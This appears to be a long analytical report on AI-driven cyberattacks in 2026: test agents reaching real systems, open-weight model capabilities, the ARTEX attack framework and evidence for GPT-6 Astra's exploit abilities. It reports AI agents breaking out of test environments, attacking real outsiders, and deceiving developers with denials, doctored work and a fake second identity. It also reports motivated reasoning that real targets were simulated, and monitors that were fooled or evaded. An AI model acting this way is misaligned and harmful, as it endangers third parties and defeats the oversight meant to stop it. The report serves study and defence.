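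The agent proposed a change to the project that contained a working fix and hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, altered its earlier work to look harmless, and used a second false identity to vouch for the first. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the change.

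If the maintainer had accepted it, the malware could have infected everyone who worked on the project or later downloaded the program. The agent also sent deceptive messages to the developers and left hidden instructions for their AI programming tools. AISI had not previously seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without being prompted. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

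### The causes investigators named

Every case depended on the agents having internet access, which they got in different ways. AISI gave it to them on purpose, Irregular did so by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. *Obsolete* questions why AISI was still running such tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. The Hugging Face case shows that relying on isolation alone is risky, because a skilled enough agent may find a way out.

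Many of the tasks were also very hard or seemed impossible. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards solutions that are more creative and more likely to break the rules. However, in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside that scope, so the faulty instructions can explain only part of its behaviour.

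AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. According to OpenAI, the instructions did name the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. Anthropic's cases are more ambiguous, because those instructions did not define the scope at all. An agent that has been told it has no internet access also has some reason to think that anything it can reach is part of the exercise. This partly excuses Opus 4.7, which attacked a company whose name matched its target's on what it took to be the exercise network, although it never checked whether it was allowed to.

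AISI considers the agent's persistence the fundamental cause. Mythos 5 deceived people because it was still trying to solve the range, and nothing suggests that it had another aim. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its four incidents, in which the models pursued only the exercises they had been given. Anthropic found no concealment or cooperation between agents in them, but AISI's incident involved both.

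### How much depended on the model

AISI's setup was part of the explanation, because an agent without internet access could not have contacted the developers. But 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. Tests that put different models in the same situation provide the best evidence that the choice of model matters.

AISI and Anthropic both published such work on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the supply-chain incident from a particular point in the transcript and let a model decide what to do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The setup and the history were the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. Every replay began after a long series of failures and false leads, a point Mythos 5 seldom reached in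 the original runs, so the 83% figure does not mean that it would launch such an attack in most cyber tests.

In a follow-up, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it misunderstood its situation. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The Indian Express reports that the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, then carried it out.

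Mythos 5 often wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but it never wrongly argued that simulated targets were real. An honest misunderstanding should produce both kinds of error. AISI calls this one-sided pattern motivated reasoning, where a model reasons towards conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

The original transcript is consistent with this. The agent at first ruled out one line of attack because it would cause real harm. It later noted that it was working on the real GitHub, which hosts the project, and that "the consequences are genuine", but it kept going. iTnews adds that the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. It could therefore have known that the site was real and still been wrong about the developers, which is why AISI's edited summaries are more informative than the transcript alone.

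Anthropic found the same fault in the PyPI incident by a different method. It showed single pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the history. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to conclude that the systems were real. The evidence was therefore sufficient, and the agent had misread it while pursuing its goal. In July, Anthropic had called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements.

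In the PyPI replays, Mythos 5 stopped when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker hints had little effect. In AISI's replays, by contrast, even a plain statement that the target was a real outsider made no difference. Testers therefore cannot count on a model like Mythos 5 to notice that an exercise has gone wrong.

Other models responded better. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built to have no solution within its scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, so developers can apparently weaken the tendency, but 30% is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems. The newer models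 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. They might therefore behave better in the real world, though the experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume so.

The setup determined whether an agent could reach real people, and the model's training had a large influence on whether it then attacked them.

### Two opposite results for Astra

OpenAI based one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second answer in the surrounding systems, which an agent could reach only by attacking something outside its task. When safeguards blocked nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so it almost always failed without cheating.

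AISI modelled its own test on the recent supply-chain attacks. It gave the agent a difficult hacking exercise, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the responses to the agent's actions, so it could not reach any real system. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's system card reports 60 cases in 499 runs, or 12%. The card came out more than three weeks before AISI's post, while AISI was still doing follow-up experiments, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the test.

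GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks much worse than Astra in OpenAI's test and much better in AISI's. The wording of the rules does not explain this difference, because both tests relied on the model to understand an unstated limit. But wording did matter for Astra, whose attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI made it clearer that the internet was out of bounds.

The shortcuts differed between the tests. OpenAI's decoys were two services inside the test infrastructure, and Astra could steal the answer by attacking them. OpenAI did not train Astra on such decoys, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so Astra may have learned to recognise this kind of shortcut. In AISI's test, the victims were outside developers, and Astra approached them in a series of steps that included some harmless contributions to their software. A model could learn not to attack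 test infrastructure and still be willing to attack outsiders.

AISI's main figure counts only completed attacks, so it also depends on a model's skill. GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect failed attempts. Skill cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

Astra asked for permission in 81% of a set of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. It went ahead in 27% of cases, sometimes after noting that no person had written the reply. An attentive supervisor could have refused permission, but there is usually nobody available to answer during a long cyber test or when an agent works overnight for a company.

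Both results are uncertain because Astra often suspected it was being tested. In AISI's simulation it sometimes spotted inaccuracies, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. In OpenAI's decoy test it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, which may have made it more careful. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore treated the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as weak evidence of how the model behaves.

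OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services do not show that Astra will stay within every limit. The most plausible reading of the two tests is that Astra leaves test infrastructure alone and follows explicit limits fairly reliably, but is much less reliable when it has to infer that outsiders are off limits.

### What evaluators changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It used the time to isolate its training systems, add network controls and expand monitoring. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which led to further restrictions. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

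Since then, OpenAI has encrypted saved versions of Astra and monitored all the work the model does with tools, including its reasoning. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a run. A new model must also pass alignment tests before employees can use it. However, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

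OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company described this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI also suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that existing protections might not be enough for later models.

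Anthropic introduced live monitors that can block an action, and found that they reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Monitors that read the transcript afterwards did less well, missing the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated misled them as well. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside companies that test unreleased models without safeguards, and has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own tests. METR is investigating the four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to staff and transcripts.

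AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and began building them for its cyber ranges. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute is introducing checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It also planned an independent review with METR. By early August, it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

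According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI then decided to run its future evaluations without internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI's later range tests of Astra followed that rule. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real attacks. An agent in these ranges can use only what the testers have supplied, so it can't look up a software manual or download a tool during an intrusion, as a human attacker can.

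## Cheaper models and ready-made attack agents, June to November 2026

Most of the agents that reached real systems in tests ran on the leading companies' models, with the filters off. An attacker outside those companies has to use a model that anyone can rent or download, and may know little about hacking. At the start of 2026 there was still good reason to doubt that such an attacker could do much damage. By November the FBI was warning about a free attack framework that people with very little technical skill were using against organisations around the world.

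### RAND's two studies

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI models help attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical training. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three chains of tasks, each leading to a complete attack. The tasks involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

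Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, but that difference was not significant either.

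A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and about 40 did not. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is up to about 22 points, so a gain of 18 points is consistent with both no effect and an effect of 40 points. The result for the harder chains is more reliable, because more than a handful of people would have completed them if the chatbot could get people through them.

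The chatbots helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave people some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

Sperisen and colleagues later used Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, to solve these same challenges in under an hour each. The whole set cost less than $20 in fees.

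The models were newer, and the agent also did work that a chatbot leaves to the user. Someone using a chatbot has to ask a useful question, run the suggested command, recognise whether it worked and describe the result to the model. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps. To separate the effects of the two changes, RAND would have to test the old models in an agent or the new ones as chatbots.

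The second study also had no novice participants. RAND's researchers ran the agent with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and inferred that a novice could do the same. This is a reasonable inference about anyone who can install Claude Code, though Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people would find installing it daunting. The researchers could also recognise when a process had hung, which a novice might not. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made inside the target, which saved time and money. A company that doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion could make the next attacker's work easier in the same way.

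By then, Amazon had seen AI help an unskilled attacker in practice, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026). In January and February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used commercial AI services to take over more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use as firewalls. The attackers got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords, and Amazon saw no sign that they exploited a flaw in the devices. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one. The individual break-ins were simple, so AI mostly provided throughput uplift. Amazon thought the same operation would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

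### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers who run open-weight models privately avoid a provider's filters and have no account for the provider to close. The danger depends on how capable those models are, which evaluators usually express as a lag behind closed models. They give open and closed models the same tests, find a leading closed model that did about as well as the best open one, and count the months between their releases.

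How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and on cyber ranges. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

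DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was similarly weak in long attacks. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks. On the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model even when it was released. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because the model could not keep a long attack going.

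Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, did better on long, multi-step attacks. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. AISI had earlier recorded averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6, from February, and 22 for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, from April. This comparison puts Kimi K3 roughly three to five months behind the leading American models, although ten runs per model make this a rough estimate.

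Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and running the attacker's code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 flaws. The two institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They switched off the American models' filters, whereas Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place.

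The security-testing company Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open models the company had tested before, including GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in the same suite. On a harder set that requires original research into flaws, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

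In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight models*, based on the newer GLM-5.3 and the group's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. Lyptus Research had used time horizons to estimate a lag of 5.7 months, The Decoder reports.

| Estimate | Open models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
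| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | Time horizons | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates concern different models at different times, so the rise from AISI's lower figures to Epoch AI's does not show that the gap widened again. They also mix skills in different proportions. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the results Z.ai published for GLM-5.3, which show how much the mix matters. On CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and on ExploitGym, with six hours per task, it developed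 130 exploits to Mythos 5's 247. An index would therefore show almost no lag if it consisted mostly of tests like CyberGym, but a long lag if it consisted of exploit-writing tests.

The choice of benchmark can also distort the figure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability rather than hacking, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores and overstate the gap.

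AISI considers it uncertain whether the lag will change. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes a 1 December post by Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He cited AISI's reports of a lag of 4 to 6 months and concluded that open models comparable to OpenAI's Astra will "likely become available" during 2027. Even a lag of 7 months from September 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical level, would end in April. But AISI measured its lag against models from before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit in July, which suggests a longer wait for that skill, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher a few months later, so the wait may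 not be very long.

### ARTEX

An attacker with a cheap model still needs a scaffold. GTG-1002 had to build its own, but from late July 2026 anyone could download one called ARTEX. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub as a tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) outlines how ARTEX works. A person names a target and an objective. A planning agent divides the objective into smaller tasks, and worker agents run security tools and interpret the results. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. If the model refuses or the provider closes the account, the user can switch to another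 and keep the rest of the system.

The FBI published an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that various attackers had used it since at least August against targets including banks, law firms, energy companies and governments. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The FBI does not say how common this was. It also notes that ARTEX's conspicuous traffic may set off alarms, but that an attack can be over before defenders have organised a response.

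The FBI found that the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it examined mostly ran on Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' reasonable ability, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". By AISI's figures, one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This is very useful for attacking many different networks that are easy to enter, but repeated attempts are of little use against a network the model can never get through.

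Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and said it was only for authorised testing. By then other people had copied and adapted it, and someone was selling a commercial version. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet, and the FBI thought the real number of installations was higher. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that this figure does not show how many were run by criminals. The security company Censys counted 1,465 machines with exposed consoles. It found at least one other common attack tool on about 10% of them, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. This is weak evidence of who ran the consoles, since a criminal could keep other tools elsewhere and a legitimate tester might own several.

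iAfrica (2026) lists some of the known attacks. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code against three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, that yielded about 8.2 million records. The third case is less clear. By iAfrica's account the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA (2026) instead attributes to CrowdStrike a figure of about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The two reports cannot both be using "breached" and "compromised" for the same thing.

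### Targeted and compromised: the ConnectWise case

The same confusion affects the best-known ARTEX attack, which involved ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to IT service providers. The company's Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, which requires wide access to each customer's tenant, an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. In October, attackers obtained credentials for ConnectWise's own apps. Anyone with these credentials could sign in to a customer's tenant as the trusted app, without any employee's password.

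Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and found that the group had used ARTEX. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's automated password guessing made more than 151,000 login attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, all of which failed. The group then used the stolen credentials to get into hundreds of tenants.

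Microsoft says the group attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA, both summarising the FBI's alert, say the attackers gained access to these tenants. NDTV Profit (2026), summarising the same alert, refers to attempted sign-ins, and IBTimes UK states that the figure does not mean 2,250 breaches. Microsoft's wording should carry the most weight because Microsoft runs the service and published the number first. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes that wording as "attempt to sign-in" and adds that most of the group's targeting failed.

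iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress initially confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants, and later found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000. Tom's Hardware adds that more than 300 of those had a successful sign-in. So the group targeted more than 2,250 tenants and entered at least about 300. Nobody has published a full count. Microsoft gave no number of compromised customers, and ConnectWise cannot see into its customers' tenants. A sign-in does not prove theft, though the attackers plainly went further in some tenants. In one, a ConnectWise app made itself a global administrator and added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other apps, one of which belonged to Huntress.

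According to Microsoft's summary, the group tried the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but in its detailed figures, that rate is the peak for failed password guesses. Tom's Hardware reports that the group used the stolen credentials in a burst of more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. That is more than 50 a minute, still far too fast for a person.

A language model may not have been needed for this step. Huntress observed that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that a script was working from a list. A program without AI could have done that once it had the credentials, though it isn't known how the attackers stole them. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the reconnaissance, password guessing and misuse of the apps. Agents could have contributed most after each sign-in, when someone has to work out what the tenant contains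 and which changes would preserve access. The published accounts don't show which parts of the attack the agents carried out and which the script did.

### Stolen keys that paid for more theft

On the day of the FBI's alert, Amazon described a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole access to AI models. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model pays for it through an API key, a secret code that identifies its account. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents searched the internet for poorly protected AI applications, took the keys stored in them, checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool. The agents themselves ran on a model paid for with the pooled keys, and Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation".

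Amazon found out because the agents carelessly sent requests to its decoys between 3 October and 5 November. These decoys imitate services that provide access to language models and are part of MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network for attracting attackers. The requests contained the agents' working records, including their instructions, plans and reported results. This evidence is unusually detailed, but much of it consists of language models' accounts of their own success. Claude had invented results in the GTG-1002 campaign, and Amazon could not verify the results these agents reported on other systems. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the software was ARTEX and that the operators had links to China.

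This campaign relates mainly to one of the five tactics a fully autonomous agent would need, acquiring money and computing power. In it, agents were apparently stealing computing power routinely. A second campaign in Amazon's records used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, though the reports do not establish that it worked.

The rest of the operation depended on people. Operators told the agents which countries to work through and in what order, to prefer companies' live systems to hobby projects, and to stay away from mainland China and government domains. The published accounts do not describe agents that paid for their own servers, copied themselves to new machines or moved when someone shut them down. A stolen key's owner or the AI provider could cancel it at any time. The software also hid itself poorly, because it sent its memory to strangers'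 machines. Amazon reports that it disrupted the campaign on 5 November, after about a month.

The pool of stolen keys could grow only if the credit on an average key paid for a search that found more than one further working key before the first was cancelled. Amazon's findings, as reported, do not include the number of new keys found per stolen key. If it was high, the operators could have left the agents alone for long periods without paying anything, and stopping the campaign would have required cancelling keys faster than the agents found them. If it was low, the stolen keys only reduced the operators' costs. In either case, the operators had automated one part of the agents' upkeep and could still direct or stop them, so the agents remained a tool by Ee and colleagues' definition.

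Amazon's decoys also recorded an intrusion that the company judged, with moderate confidence, to be the work of an autonomous agent. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the intruder entered a decoy server of a type that connects AI agents to other software, found cloud credentials there and tried them within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It explored the cloud account and took steps to keep its access. However, Amazon had built the decoy to let attackers in, and the episode does not show who started the agent or what it would have done later.

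Attackers are increasingly targeting AI applications. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026, and 6.2 million in the third. Attackers can run more agents with each key they steal.

### Modest models against neglected systems

None of these attackers needed the best model available. The FortiGate attackers exploited weak passwords, the key thieves exploited badly protected applications, and many ARTEX users ran one of the cheapest model families on the market. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, old services and staff tools, and the valve-maker's customer portal is one of these systems.

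Frontier tests are poor at measuring this risk because they measure how often a model gets through one difficult network. A criminal with a cheap agent can attack many networks, and the total gain depends on the number of attempts as much as on the success rate. If iAfrica's figures for Vapor Panda are right, the group got into about one in twenty of its targets and still had at least nine victims. A model that completed a cyber range at that rate would look unimpressive. The damage also depends on factors that no model test includes, such as how many neglected systems an attacker can reach and whether anyone is watching them.

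Better basic security would therefore prevent many of these attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* argued in August that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit at scale but does not yet create a way in "where cyber-hygiene is sound". The attack on ConnectWise's customers complicates that argument, because it started from a security failure that was not their own. A customer with strong passwords and up-to-date software could still have let the attackers in because it had trusted a supplier's app.

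Installing updates promptly may also protect users less than it used to. Firefox's developers work in public, so a security fix can appear in the browser's source code before the update that contains it reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed a single click from the victim. Even someone who installed every update on the day it came out would have been vulnerable until then to an attacker using GLM-5.3, which is free to download.

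## Attacks on hardened targets, September to December 2026

The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported started from fixes the browser's developers had written. Attackers who find a flaw before anyone has fixed it are harder to stop, and the ability to find such flaws is part of OpenAI's Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level, and it released the model two days later.

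OpenAI summarised its decision in terms of the zero-day condition for that level, not the end-to-end condition. Most of its evidence came from attacks on single programs rather than whole networks.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI had retired its older hacking exercises because they no longer challenged its models. One of the harder tests it adopted was ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. The agent receives V8's source code, the change that fixed the flaw and a short description of the flaw, but no input that triggers it. The score for each flaw is the number of abilities, out of 16, that the agent shows over five attempts, and one attempt that runs the attacker's code earns full marks.

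Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. The leading American models had averaged 76% in July, although OpenAI has since changed its scoring, which raises results slightly. Astra may also have seen these flaws, or exploits for them, in its training data. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well Astra can exploit a flaw it has never seen.

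To rule out memorised answers, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra could still draw on general techniques for attacking V8, as a human specialist would. It achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Astra ran with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders, which is wider than an ordinary customer's.

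During these runs, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. This is more relevant to the Critical level than the score is, because the 20 flaws were already public and the zero-day condition applies only to unknown ones.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra two widely used products, a browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. The experts could only supervise for safety and check the results, whereas in most such research a person suggests where to look and stops the agent from following dead ends. Astra had the products' source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

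After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a prepared file, the finished exploit escaped the sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the computer.

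Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the operating system in no more than 12 hours. OpenAI's September announcement describes an exploit that combined several flaws, while the system card published two days later describes an exploit that used only one of several flaws Astra had found. Both documents describe a complete exploit, which GPT-5.5 had failed to produce without help after days of work on similar software.

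These results satisfy most of the zero-day condition for the two products. The experts intervened once in the browser test, but they gave Astra a harder target rather than advice on how to attack it. The evidence is weaker for the requirement that a model can do this in "many" hardened systems, because the results cover only two products.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, covered more software. It has 22 challenges built around components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But OpenAI runs these components inside stronger barriers and does not rely on them for its security, so success against them is weaker evidence than the browser attack that a model can breach hardened systems.

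### FrontierCyber

Tests with planted flaws can overstate a model's ability to find real ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* covers a report by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. All nine frontier models tested on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library scored zero, though a single flaw is a small sample.

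Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark whose targets are real products, such as phones, databases and image-processing software, with no planted flaws. Each model starts with the same access and tools and has the same goal, such as reading a phone's messages, and proves success by recovering a hidden string. Irregular does not know in advance how a model could reach the goal. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, so a success does not always involve a zero-day.

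Because the challenges have no known solution, Irregular has to estimate how hard each one is. It considers factors such as how closely other researchers have examined the software and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine, then labels the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Difficulty changes as companies fix flaws and researchers publish new techniques, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

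Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber and two other sets of tests. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with several stages, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
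| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels don't predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The increase from 34 to 86 solved challenges is therefore more informative than the score at any one level. The zeros on Elite challenges are hard to interpret, since a model with a true success rate of 40% would fail all seven about 3% of the time.

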